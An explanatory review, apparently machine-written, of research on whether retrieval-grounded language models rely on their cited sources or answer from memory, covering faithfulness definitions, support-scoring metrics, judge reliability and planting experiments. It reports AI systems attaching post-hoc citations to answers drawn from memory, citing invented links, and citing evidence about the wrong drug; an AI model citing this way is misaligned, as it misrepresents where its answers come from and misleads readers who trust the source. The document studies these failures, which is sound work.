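# Measuring whether retrieval-grounded models rely on their sources or on memory

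## What does it mean for an answer to rely on a retrieved source?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text and picks up many facts in the process, so it can name the capital of Germany without looking anything up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model together with the question. The model then writes an answer, often with citations to the documents. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do assistants that answer from a hospital's guidelines or a law firm's files.

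*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes the citation marker as "a promise about provenance", meaning that readers who follow it will find where the sentence came from. A model can break that promise even when the cited document supports the sentence, because it may have produced the answer from what it learned in training and then attached a document that happens to agree. Detecting this requires first defining what it means for an answer to come from a document.

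### From question to cited answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method under this name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. A question becomes a vector too, and the retriever picks the few passages whose vectors match it best. The system joins each passage to the question and feeds the combined text to the generator, in their case a language model called BART with 400 million weights. With x for the question, z for a passage and y for the answer, one version of their system computes

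p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z)

The first factor is the retriever's weighting of the passage, and the second is the probability that the generator assigns to the answer, given the question and that passage. Later systems commonly skip the sum and put all the retrieved passages into a single input. The *context* is the text the model receives for a given question, including the retrieved documents.

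Standard RAG does not by itself produce references to the retrieved documents, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers on generating text with evidence. A designer has to add a citation mechanism, such as an instruction to end every sentence with a passage number.

### Parametric memory

In the formula, θ stands for the generator's weights and appears in every term of the sum, whichever passages the retriever returns. Lewis and colleagues called these weights the *parametric memory*, in contrast to the index of documents. The term now commonly covers whatever a model can state from training alone. Researchers test this memory by asking the model a question without documents, and its response is the *closed-book answer*. Lewis and colleagues reported that a closed-book model with 11 billion weights gave exactly the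 expected answer to 34.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries, while the best RAG system reached 44.5%.

Giving a model documents does not switch off its memory. The same weights process the passages and hold the facts, and an instruction to use only the passages is more text for those weights to process. Lewis and colleagues already saw signs of this on Natural Questions, where their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases in which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. A system that copies its answers out of passages would score zero on those cases. Some of these correct answers may not come from memory, since a passage can hold clues to an answer without containing it word for word.

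In their other observation, the system was writing a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. As it began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the calculation gave most weight to a passage that mentions the book. After the first word or so, the weight spread evenly over the passages. BART on its own, with no passages, could finish the title from its opening words. The passage apparently prompted the start of the title and memory supplied the rest, so the origin of an answer can change within a few words.

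### True, supported, relied on

A model *relies* on a cited passage when the passage causally affects the claim, so that changing the passage could have changed the claim. This is separate from whether the passage *supports* the claim, which means that the passage, read on its own, backs it, and from whether the claim is true.

A source can support a false claim, as when a model repeats a document's error and cites the document accurately. A source can also support a claim without the model having relied on it, which is harder to see. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that is asked about drug interactions, recalls the answer from training, and then cites a document that confirms it. Checking the document against the claim shows whether the source could support the claim, but not whether it caused the model to make it.

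Worledge, Shen and colleagues made much the same distinction earlier, in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023). They call a source *corroborative* if it supports the output and *contributive* if it influenced the model to produce that output. They mostly use *contributive* for training data, but later authors also apply it to documents in the context.

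When a claim is true and the cited document supports it, whether the claim's origin matters depends on the purpose of the citation. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, argue that citations exist so that readers can verify a response, and that a model should therefore cite the relevant document even when the information is already in its parametric memory. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, take the opposite view, arguing that a model that answers from memory should omit the citation or list "model memory" as the source. Their concern is for readers who cannot easily check a dense legal or medical text and so judge the answer by the standing of the source it cites. These readers would trust an answer from the model's memory because of a document it did not come from.

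Reliance on sources also matters for keeping a system up to date. Lewis and colleagues considered it a strength of RAG that you can update a system's knowledge by replacing its documents. This works only for answers that rely on the documents, because correcting a document doesn't change an answer the model gives from memory.

### The capital of Germany

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with one question, "What is the capital of Germany?" They imagine a model that remembers that Berlin is the capital and always gives that answer with a citation. In most cases, the retriever returns two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one stating that Bonn no longer is.

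In a *faithful citation*, the model takes Berlin from a document and cites that document. In a *citation of related text*, the model cites something it used to compose the answer but that does not contain the claim. The note about Bonn would be an example, because it is relevant to the question but does not mention Berlin. In a *correct but unfaithful citation*, the model takes Berlin from memory, then finds a document that also contains it and cites that. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. For an *incorrect citation*, they change the documents so that one gives Bonn as the capital and neither contains Berlin. The model still answers Berlin and cites one of them.

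| Case | Does the cited document support the claim? | Did the model rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful citation | Yes | Yes |
| Citation of related text | No | Yes |
| Correct but unfaithful citation | Yes | No |
| Incorrect citation | No | No |

A reader who opens the cited document can fill in the middle column but not the last one. The faithful citation and the correct but unfaithful one have the same sentence, marker and cited document, so any score computed from only the answer and the document must be the same for both.

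Post-rationalisation can also produce citations that are visibly wrong. Wallat and colleagues add a document whose only relevant content is that Berlin has the best night-life. A model that already has its answer and looks for support in a shallow way, such as by matching words, may cite this document because it contains the word "Berlin". A support check detects that error, but it does not detect when the model chose an agreeing document in the same shallow way.

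Van Dort and Heuss conclude from the identical outputs that faithfulness "is not observable from input-output behavior alone", and that one has to look inside the model. This is right for a single run but too strong for several, because an experimenter can change the documents, ask again and see whether the answer or the citation changes. Wallat and colleagues used a test of this kind. Such a test gives evidence, though indirect, about the last column of the table.

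### A definition and two conditions

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as follows. Let s be a statement in the answer, c the claim that it expresses, and A the set of documents retrieved as context. The citation of document a for s is faithful if

- a belongs to A,
- a supports c, and
- a causally affected c.

*Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in sustainable finance, adopts the definition and labels its parts existence, support and causality. In the terms used above, a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the answer, and the answer relies on it.

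The distinction between statement and claim is needed because models often attach a citation to a fragment of text. In an answer about penguins, the citation may follow the single word "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin. Far fewer documents support that claim than contain the word "tallest".

"Causally affected" leaves a good deal open. The definition is a yes-or-no matter, but influence comes in degrees, and where memory and document both give Berlin the model may draw on both. Wallat and colleagues concede that the definition is somewhat abstract and that no single agreed test exists for it. They offer two more concrete conditions that any faithful citation should meet:

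1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the same statement in another way, for instance from another document or from memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

Condition 1 is hard to test because of its second clause. Suppose an experimenter changes "Berlin" to "Munich" in the cited document and the model still answers "Berlin". The model may never have used the document, or it may have used the original version and fallen back on memory when the edit made the text implausible. The output is the same in both cases, and Wallat and colleagues judged that current techniques could not examine the model's internal workings well enough to distinguish them. They instead tested condition 2 by inserting words from an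 answer into unrelated documents.

Both conditions are necessary, so a model that breaks either one has behaved unfaithfully. Meeting both is not sufficient, because the model may still have answered from memory and chosen its document carefully.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Faithfulness also has a second meaning in this literature, which is easy to confuse with the first. In research on explaining models, it means how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use it this way in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws the same contrast and adds that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results vary across tasks and models. Wallat and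 colleagues treat a citation as a kind of explanation and take the term from this research.

In evaluations of RAG systems, an answer is usually called faithful if the retrieved text supports it. *Ragas* (Es, James et al., 2023), a widely cited set of automatic measures, defines an answer as faithful if its claims can be inferred from the context. This definition does not depend on how the model arrived at the claims.

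Confusing whether a source supports an answer with whether the model relied on that source leads to wrong readings of results. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) had several systems answer scientific questions from ten supplied documents. A second language model split each answer into claims and judged whether the cited documents backed them. Michaels and Johnson call the share of backed claims "Citation Faithfulness". Their own baseline system scored 0.741, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 0.417. They took the low figure to indicate "low reliance on cited contexts".

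But the score measures support, so a claim can fail because the model wrote from memory, misread the document, or drew on one document and cited another. The last may well have happened here, since the same model scored 0.559 when the judge could use all ten documents. The score alone does not establish Michaels and Johnson's reading, just as a high score would not have established reliance, but they also audited the model's traces by hand, which is separate evidence for it. From here on, *support* and *reliance* keep the meanings given above, and *citation faithfulness* means both together, as Wallat and colleagues define it.

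### When the citation is made

How much a citation can reveal about reliance depends partly on the moment at which the system produces it.

Some systems choose the evidence before they write. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model copies relevant spans from the documents, then groups them into clusters, one for each planned sentence. It writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own cluster and the sentences before it, and the spans in the cluster become the citation. This ties evidence to text more tightly than the other arrangements do, though parametric memory still affects every step. The model may pick a span because it matches an answer already in memory, and it may add something the span lacks. In one version of the paper's question-answering test, an automatic classifier labelled 78.7% of the sentences as supported by the selected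 spans. Some of the others may be supported but mislabelled.

More commonly, the model writes the citations along with the answer. Wallat and colleagues note that such citations may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be. Commercial products can guarantee something narrower. In *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, Anthropic promises "valid pointers to the provided documents", because software extracts the cited text from the documents instead of having the model retype it. This meets the existence condition, ruling out invented sources, but does not guarantee support or causality. In one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, van Dort and Heuss found that the decision to cite depended heavily on matching names between question and document, a process that may run alongside answer generation without being part of it.

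The remaining option is to add citations afterwards. In the simplest design, the model answers without any documents, and a search then looks for passages that support what it wrote. Such a passage cannot have caused the claim, because the claim came first. In a variant, the model sees retrieved documents when it writes, but a separate search supplies the citations later. Wallat and colleagues call both designs unfaithful "by design". That is slightly harsh for the variant, since the later search may return the document the model used, though only by luck. The search takes the finished text as its input, so it returns the same citation whether the model copied that text from a document or recalled it.

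The argument covers only methods that work from the text. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes other methods that also run after the answer is complete but trace its sources through attention patterns or other signals inside the model, so they have access to information about how the answer was produced. Users also can't always tell when a system found the pages it links to. Google's *AI features and your website*, as worded in May 2026, describes models that identify "more supporting web pages" while a response is in progress. A link beside such a response may lead to a page that contributed nothing to the sentence next to it.

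Citations added after an answer is written can still be useful. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares them with citations written along with the answer and recommends the post-hoc kind as the first choice for high-stakes work. On one benchmark, the advanced post-hoc method included 75% of the expected citations, against 37% for its generation-time counterpart, and was also more accurate. The recommendation is based on precision, recall, their combination, coverage and speed, which are reasonable grounds for a reader who wants a passage to check the answer against. These measures don't show whether the model used the passage, and in the simplest post-hoc design it certainly did not.

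## How is it scored whether a cited source supports a claim?

Anyone who has both texts can check whether a source supports a claim, but a long report may have hundreds of citations, so most published scores come from an automated procedure. The procedure splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with its cited passages, and has a judge decide whether the passages support the claim. The judge can be a person, an entailment model (a classifier trained to predict whether one text follows from another), or a general language model with written instructions.

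Measured this way, the share of unsupported citations in recent systems ranges from about 3% to more than 80%. Some of that spread comes from differences between the systems, but a good deal also comes from how researchers split answers into claims, pair the claims with cited sources and judge whether the sources support them.

### From annotators to an automatic score

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021) sets out the standard on which later scores build, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A statement meets the standard if it is true based solely on the source, so annotators must set aside anything they know from elsewhere. Human annotators applied it to the output of several models that answered questions in a conversation, summarised text, and described tables in words. Each task supplies the source from which the model is supposed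 to take its content, so annotators know where to look.

Scoring needs further rules when an answer draws on many documents and cites several of them in one sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) provides these rules in a benchmark called ALCE. The benchmark contains 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, and a system must answer them from a large collection of 100-word passages and cite the passages by number. ALCE treats each sentence as one statement and allows it at most three citations. An entailment model with 11 billion weights replaces the annotators.

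Write C for the set of passages that sentence s cites, and φ(p, s) = 1 if the entailment model finds that text p entails s, and 0 if it does not. *Citation recall* is 1 for a sentence if

C is not empty, and φ(C, s) = 1

where the software joins all the passages in C into one text. Averaged over the sentences, this gives the share of the answer that its citations fully support. *Citation precision* applies to each citation separately and looks for ones that contribute nothing. A citation c is irrelevant if

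φ(c, s) = 0, and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation is irrelevant if the cited passage does not support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations support the sentence without it. A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant.

Consider an answer of four sentences with five citations.

| Sentence | Its citations | Recall | Precision |
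|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supports it alone, B adds nothing | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| 2 | C does not support it | 0 | C: 0 |
| 3 | D and E support it only jointly | 1 | D: 1, E: 1 |
| 4 | None | 0 | – |

Recall is 2/4 and precision is 3/5. B scores 0 because A supports the sentence without it. Neither D nor E supports its sentence alone, but removing either one leaves the sentence unsupported, so both count toward precision. Sentence 4 has no citation, so it lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. A system could therefore raise its precision by citing sources only where they clearly support the claim, so the two scores should be read together.

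Gao and colleagues checked the entailment model against human annotators, and it agreed with them on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. They also acknowledge that their rules do not account for citations that support only part of a sentence. Suppose sentence 3 reads "The treaty was signed in 1783 and ratified in 1784", where passage D supports the signing date and passage E the ratification date. If the answer cites only D, the sentence gets a recall of 0 and D a precision of 0, although D supports half of what the sentence states. If the answer cites D together with another passage that covers both dates, D counts as "irrelevant". *ALiiCE* (2024) shows an example of this second case from ALCE's own data, in which a reasonable citation counts as redundant, and proposes scoring each claim within a sentence separately.

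### Splitting and pairing

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, splits answers more finely and pairs statements with sources differently. The team put 303 questions to public search engines and research agents and reported the results as of August 2025. GPT-5 breaks each answer into statements and checks every statement against every source the system listed, including sources the statement does not cite. This produces two grids, with statements as rows and sources as columns. The citation grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the support grid marks which sources support it.

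*Citation accuracy* is the number of cells marked in both grids divided by the number marked in the citation grid. *Citation thoroughness* is the same count divided by the number of cells marked in the support grid. In the method's worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of which point to a supporting source, and the support grid has ten marked cells. Accuracy is therefore 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10.

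Filling in the whole support grid took about 80,000 checks, but it reveals statements that no listed source supports. You.com's deep-research mode had a citation accuracy of 72.3%, yet 74.6% of the statements relevant to the question in the same answers had no support in any listed source. Accuracy is an average over citations, so a few well-sourced statements with several citations each can keep it high even when most of the answer is unsupported.

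The grid also treats joint support differently from ALCE. Each cell holds a verdict on one statement and one source, so if two sources support a statement only jointly, both count as failures. In the four-sentence answer above, only A is then an accurate citation, so accuracy is 1/5, while ALCE's precision was 3/5. Both figures are valid, because a reader who opens only D won't find the whole claim, but one who opens both D and E will.

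Citations also don't mark where their claims begin. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) assume that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it, which is how people often cite. If sentence 4 came first in the example, this rule would test it against A and B, whereas ALCE would count it as uncited.

Errors in extracting claims can be mistaken for errors by the model being tested. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had a language model judge citations that AI agents produced while researching open biomedical questions. About 11% of the extracted "claims" were only fragments of references, and the judge had marked their citations as unsupported because there was no claim to assess. Jeong extracted and judged the claims again with a language model, and found that only 20.4% of the citations did not support their claims.

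### Working links and unsupportive pages

Some citations fail before anyone checks them for support, because the web address is dead. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested every web address that ten commercial systems had cited and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. They call a dead address stale if the archive has a copy and hallucinated if it doesn't.

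Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the addresses were dead, depending on the system, and between 3.0% and 13.3% had no archived copy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep-research mode had the highest rate of both. In OpenAI's deep-research agent, 10.1% of addresses were dead but only 3.5% lacked an archived copy, so most of the dead ones had once been real pages. None of the dead addresses from four other OpenAI models with search had an archived copy, which suggests that these models made them up. A model cannot have read a page that never existed, so this is one of the few checks on a finished answer that gives evidence of whether the model relied on its sources.

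However, the archive is incomplete, so a real page that nobody archived counts as invented. This raises the estimated rates of invented addresses, although Rao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds.

Invented links are also fairly easy to remove. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, and GPT-5.1's fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. Between 10% and 20% of the links in the final answers remained unclassified, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visits.

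A valid link is weak evidence of support. In Jeong's audit, only 0.7% of 4,863 cited identifiers, such as PubMed article numbers, were invented. A language model then read the title and abstract for each of 4,649 real citations and found full support for 37.4% of them, partial support for 46.7% and none for 15.9%. One agent wrote that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91% and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the correct trial in its text, but it gave the wrong identifier.

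Onweller and colleagues measured links, relevance and support side by side. They gave 14 language models research questions to answer with web search, then fetched the cited pages. A language model judged whether each page was on the claim's topic and, separately, whether it supported the facts in the claim.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
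| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, so it may have missed relevant material further down. If so, the true gap between relevance and support is larger than the measured one.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times a model could call its tools, from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's support score fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%, while relevance never dropped below 92%. They attribute the fall to information overload. That is plausible, but they judged each claim against one page at a time, as *DeepTRACE* does, so an answer loses points for a claim drawn from several pages even if those pages together support it. More searching may well produce more such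 claims.

### How well the judges agree with people

All of these percentages can change severalfold depending on the judge. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic judges on the same cited answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

To see why, they tested the judges on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labelled. These are the results for three of them:

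| Judge | Supported pairs it accepted | Unsupported pairs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check attribution | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, a general language model | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore-3B accepted nearly half of the bad citations, and DeBERTa-NLI rejected three quarters of the good ones. Much of the difference between a rate of 3% and one of 18% therefore comes from how many good citations the judge rejects.

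Adjusting a score for the judge's known error rates probably won't correct it, because those rates can differ widely between collections. DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the supported pairs in the labelled set, but it flagged at most about 18% of the citations in the agents' answers, most of which were presumably sound.

On 300 cited sentences, three of the judges largely agreed about which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation as unsupported, another passed it 60% to 80% of the time. A system that warns users about doubtful citations would therefore show quite different warnings depending on which judge it used.

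Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested whether eight language-model judges could detect claims that their cited sources did not support. They took a long report on 25 topics and edited about 60% of its sourced claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. The judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the edits, depending on the type of edit. The judges more often made the opposite error, rejecting between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. The larger and more expensive judges were not reliably better, and the differences among all eight on factual support were within statistical noise.

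Six language models voted on the correct labels in this benchmark, and a human reviewer then checked them. Two of the eight judges were among those six models, which should, if anything, raise the judges' scores. Even so, on claims where the six had disagreed about support, no judge matched the reviewer's final label more than 67% of the time.

Comparisons with independent human labels are rarer and smaller. Researchers often report Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In Jeong's study, two language models from different companies reached a κ of 0.755 with each other on whether a citation supported its claim. Agreement with non-expert human checkers was only 0.29 and 0.51, and the people flagged fewer citations than the models did. So two models can agree closely while applying a different standard from people. Jeong's second judge also gave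 a lower overall rate than the first, 10.6% instead of 15.9%, and medical experts have not yet determined which is more accurate. For *DeepTRACE*, two annotators labelled 100 pairs, and their labels had a correlation of 0.62 with the judge's, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement.

Language models were much better judges in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), where three attorneys and three models graded answers against 341 specific criteria. Individual attorneys agreed with the attorneys' majority vote with a κ of 0.644, while the models reached 0.708 to 0.726. This comparison favours the attorneys, because each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority. The result shows that language models can grade legal answers well, but they may not check citations as well, because deciding whether a long source supports a sentence may be harder than deciding whether an answer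 meets a stated criterion.

### Pages on the right topic

Judges have the most trouble recognizing that a citation doesn't support a claim when the two share a subject and vocabulary. For example, a passage reporting that patients who took a drug had fewer strokes contains nearly every word of the claim that the drug prevents strokes. It doesn't establish that claim, because the patients who took the drug may have differed from the others in other ways.

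Goo and colleagues measured how much a judge's ability to catch unsupported citations depends on the examples used to set its threshold. Their judge scores each pair of claim and cited passage from 0 to 1 and flags citations that score below the threshold. They first set the threshold to catch 90% of easy negatives, which were passages from the right paper that did not answer the question. At that threshold, the judge caught 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported by an on-topic passage. The easy passages scored 0.20 on average, and the on-topic ones scored 0.50. When they reset the threshold using harder examples like these, the judge caught the intended share again but also sent more good citations to human review.

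This makes the choice of test examples important. A judge can score very well on a test that pairs claims with random or neighbouring passages, and such tests are easy to build because nobody has to label the examples. Real miscitations are seldom random, because a search engine picked the pages for their resemblance to the question.

The wording of the instructions can also lead judges to confuse whether a page is on topic with whether it supports the claim. Leung and colleagues give the example of a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The page is relevant but contradicts the claim. But when judging relevance, they also told judges to consider whether the page provided "supporting information for the claims". Judges disagreed about relevance most often on pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

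In a more dangerous version, the cited evidence is about the wrong thing. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studies medical systems that answer a question about one drug with clinical evidence about another. Suppose a doctor asks about drug X, and the answer reads "In a phase 3 trial, relapses fell by 30%", with a citation to a trial of drug Y. The software checks that sentence on its own. Because the sentence doesn't name a drug and the cited trial supports it word for word, the answer passes the support check even though it misleads the doctor.

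Across 13 models, this happened in 8% to 87% of cases under the most adverse test conditions, and models with extra medical training were among the worst. In a system already in use, Caruzzo and colleagues found it for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, and for 13.6% where the drug was recently approved. These everyday rates are much lower than the adversarial ones, but still high for a clinical tool. A dedicated check of whether the evidence concerns the drug in the question caught 98.7% of these errors, and 97.0% of the errors it flagged were real. The judges therefore seem to miss these errors less because they lack the ability than because of the question researchers ask them.

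### Full marks without reading anything

Even a flawless judge would measure only whether a source supports a claim, not whether the model relied on it. In ALCE, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without documents, then used a search program to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. On one dataset, this closed-book system scored 26.7% for both recall and precision. (The two scores are equal because each sentence has one citation, which counts as irrelevant only if it fails to support the sentence.) About a quarter of the sentences therefore had a supporting citation, although the model had not relied on any passage.

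The score is low, but it would be easy to raise. For each sentence, the program could try many passages, cite the first one that the entailment model accepts, and delete the sentence if it finds none. Every remaining sentence would then have one citation that fully supports it, so citation recall and precision would both be 100%, even though the model had written each sentence from memory. Deleting sentences might make the answer less complete, but ALCE measures that separately.

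Gao and colleagues also tested the reverse, returning the top retrieved passage as the answer and citing that same passage. This got almost perfect citation scores too. An answer can therefore earn full marks whether it depends completely on the cited source or not at all.

The same ambiguity affects ordinary systems. With five passages in its context, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% on the same dataset, and its answers contained 40.4% of the expected facts, compared with 38.3% without any passages. ChatGPT could therefore have supplied nearly as many of the facts from memory alone, and the citation score doesn't show how many it did. A low score is also ambiguous, because the agent in Jeong's vaccine example may have read the right trial and printed the wrong identifier.

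Ranking models by support score can misrepresent how much they depend on their documents. *The Hallucination Dependence Index* compares four models on 119 lung-cancer cases, with and without the documents. With documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a support score of 93.2% and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash had 81.9%. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Flash made unsupported claims in 64.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 91.5%. Comparing the two conditions reversed the models' ranking by support alone.

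The difference also matters for training. Leung and colleagues tested citation judges partly because developers can use the judges' verdicts as rewards when they train a model to cite. Such a reward is the same whether a claim came from the source or from memory, so it doesn't train the model to rely on the source.

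## Do models cite sources for answers they already had?

Language models sometimes attach citations to answers they gave from memory, but how often they do so is uncertain. The widely quoted figure of 57% comes from a narrower test of whether a model will cite a document because it contains the words of the answer.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues designed the test to check whether irrelevant documents change a model's citations, which would break one of their conditions for a faithful citation. They ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-weight model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They compressed the weights to 4 bits each so that the model would fit on a single graphics processor. The questions came from Natural Questions, and for each one the model received the top five Wikipedia passages from a search.

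The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question. Asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. The experimenters paste the cited words, "Carl Weathers", into a passage that does not make the claim. In this example, it is an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its context.
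4. The experimenters check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same words.

In this case it did. The second answer cited the Nixon article, which has no information about *Rocky*, as well as passages 1 and 2. The cited words were usually a name or a short phrase, with a median length of four tokens (words or parts of words), so pasting them into a passage rarely added the whole claim.

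Wallat and colleagues planted words in three kinds of passage.

| Passage that received the words | Reruns | Original words reappeared in the answer | Model cited the planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from a search for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited by the model for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

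The percentages leave out reruns in which the original words did not reappear, because there was then no matching citation to compare.

### What the 57% counts

The preprint abstract of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", and the published abstract has nearly the same wording. Read literally, this means that more than half of Command R+'s citations could be unfaithful.

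The 57% (273 out of 476 in the table) is the share of reruns in which the model cited a planted passage that it had previously judged relevant. The figure excludes the model's ordinary citations, such as those to passages 1 and 2 in the *Rocky* example, and all of those citations may be faithful. The paper's conclusion is more accurate in stating that up to 57% of "such insertions" led to post-rationalisation.

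Leaving out the other reruns also raises the rate. If the model never cited the planted passage in those reruns, the rate would be 273 out of 702 (39%) for relevant passages and 9% for random ones.

All these rates describe how easily planted words can mislead the model. Ordinary passages, like the document about Berlin's night-life, also contain an answer's words by accident. The test doesn't measure how often this happens, which depends on the collection.

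### Word matching or memory?

The planting test gives evidence about how a model finds a document to cite, but much less about whether the answer came from memory, which post-rationalisation also requires. A model could take the answer "Carl Weathers" from passage 1 and then cite every passage containing the name. It would cite the Nixon article too, even though its citation of passage 1 is faithful. A model that answered from memory could produce the same output.

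A follow-up by Wallat and colleagues helps a little. To confirm that the planted passages did not contain the claims, they took the cases where the model had cited a planted passage and asked it again with fewer passages. The table shows how often the model repeated its original statement.

| Passage that received the words | Cases | With all the originally cited passages | With one of them | With only the planted passage |
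|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 116 | 35 | 35 | 18 |
| Relevant but uncited | 273 | 111 | 100 | 57 |
| Cited for something else | 290 | 115 | 93 | 40 |

Given only the planted passage, models made the statement again in 14% to 21% of cases, while Wallat and colleagues had expected almost none. A reader could not learn from the Nixon article who played Apollo Creed. A model that answers "Carl Weathers" when given that article either remembers the actor, perhaps with the planted name as a hint, or guesses that the out-of-place name is the answer. A closed-book run would help separate these explanations, but the follow-up did not include one.

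The model repeated the statement about two to three times as often when given the originally cited passages as when given the planted one. If it had answered all these questions from memory whatever the passages contained, the rates should have been similar. So some of the cases that Wallat and colleagues count as post-rationalised were probably answers from the documents with a mistaken extra citation. This isn't conclusive, because a model trained to answer from documents may decline to answer when it sees only an irrelevant document, even if it knows the answer. But it does mean nobody knows in how many of the 273 cases the model answered from memory.

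The model also wasn't matching words alone, which would have led it to cite random and relevant passages about equally often. It cited the random passages 12% of the time and the relevant ones 57%. If a relevant passage described the making of *Rocky* without naming the cast, a hurried human reader might also accept it as support once "Carl Weathers" was added at the end. A relevant passage is also more likely than Nixon's speech to share names with the question, and such matches strongly influenced citing in the model that van Dort and Heuss studied.

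### The reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the planting test in September 2026 on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added the comparison the original lacked. They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Three draw on Wikipedia (Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID), and the fourth, RAGTruth, draws on other web pages. The model received five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

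From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and appended them to a passage that the sentence did not cite. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article was still in its context.

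To isolate the effect of planting, they ran the same contexts without the planted words and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

For relevant but uncited passages, the second term is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original context, and because the model always chose the most probable next token, it gave its original answer, which did not cite that passage. Random passages needed new runs because the model might cite a swapped-in passage even without the planted words. It did so in only 17 of 7,625 runs.

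| Dataset | Relevant but uncited passage | Random passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

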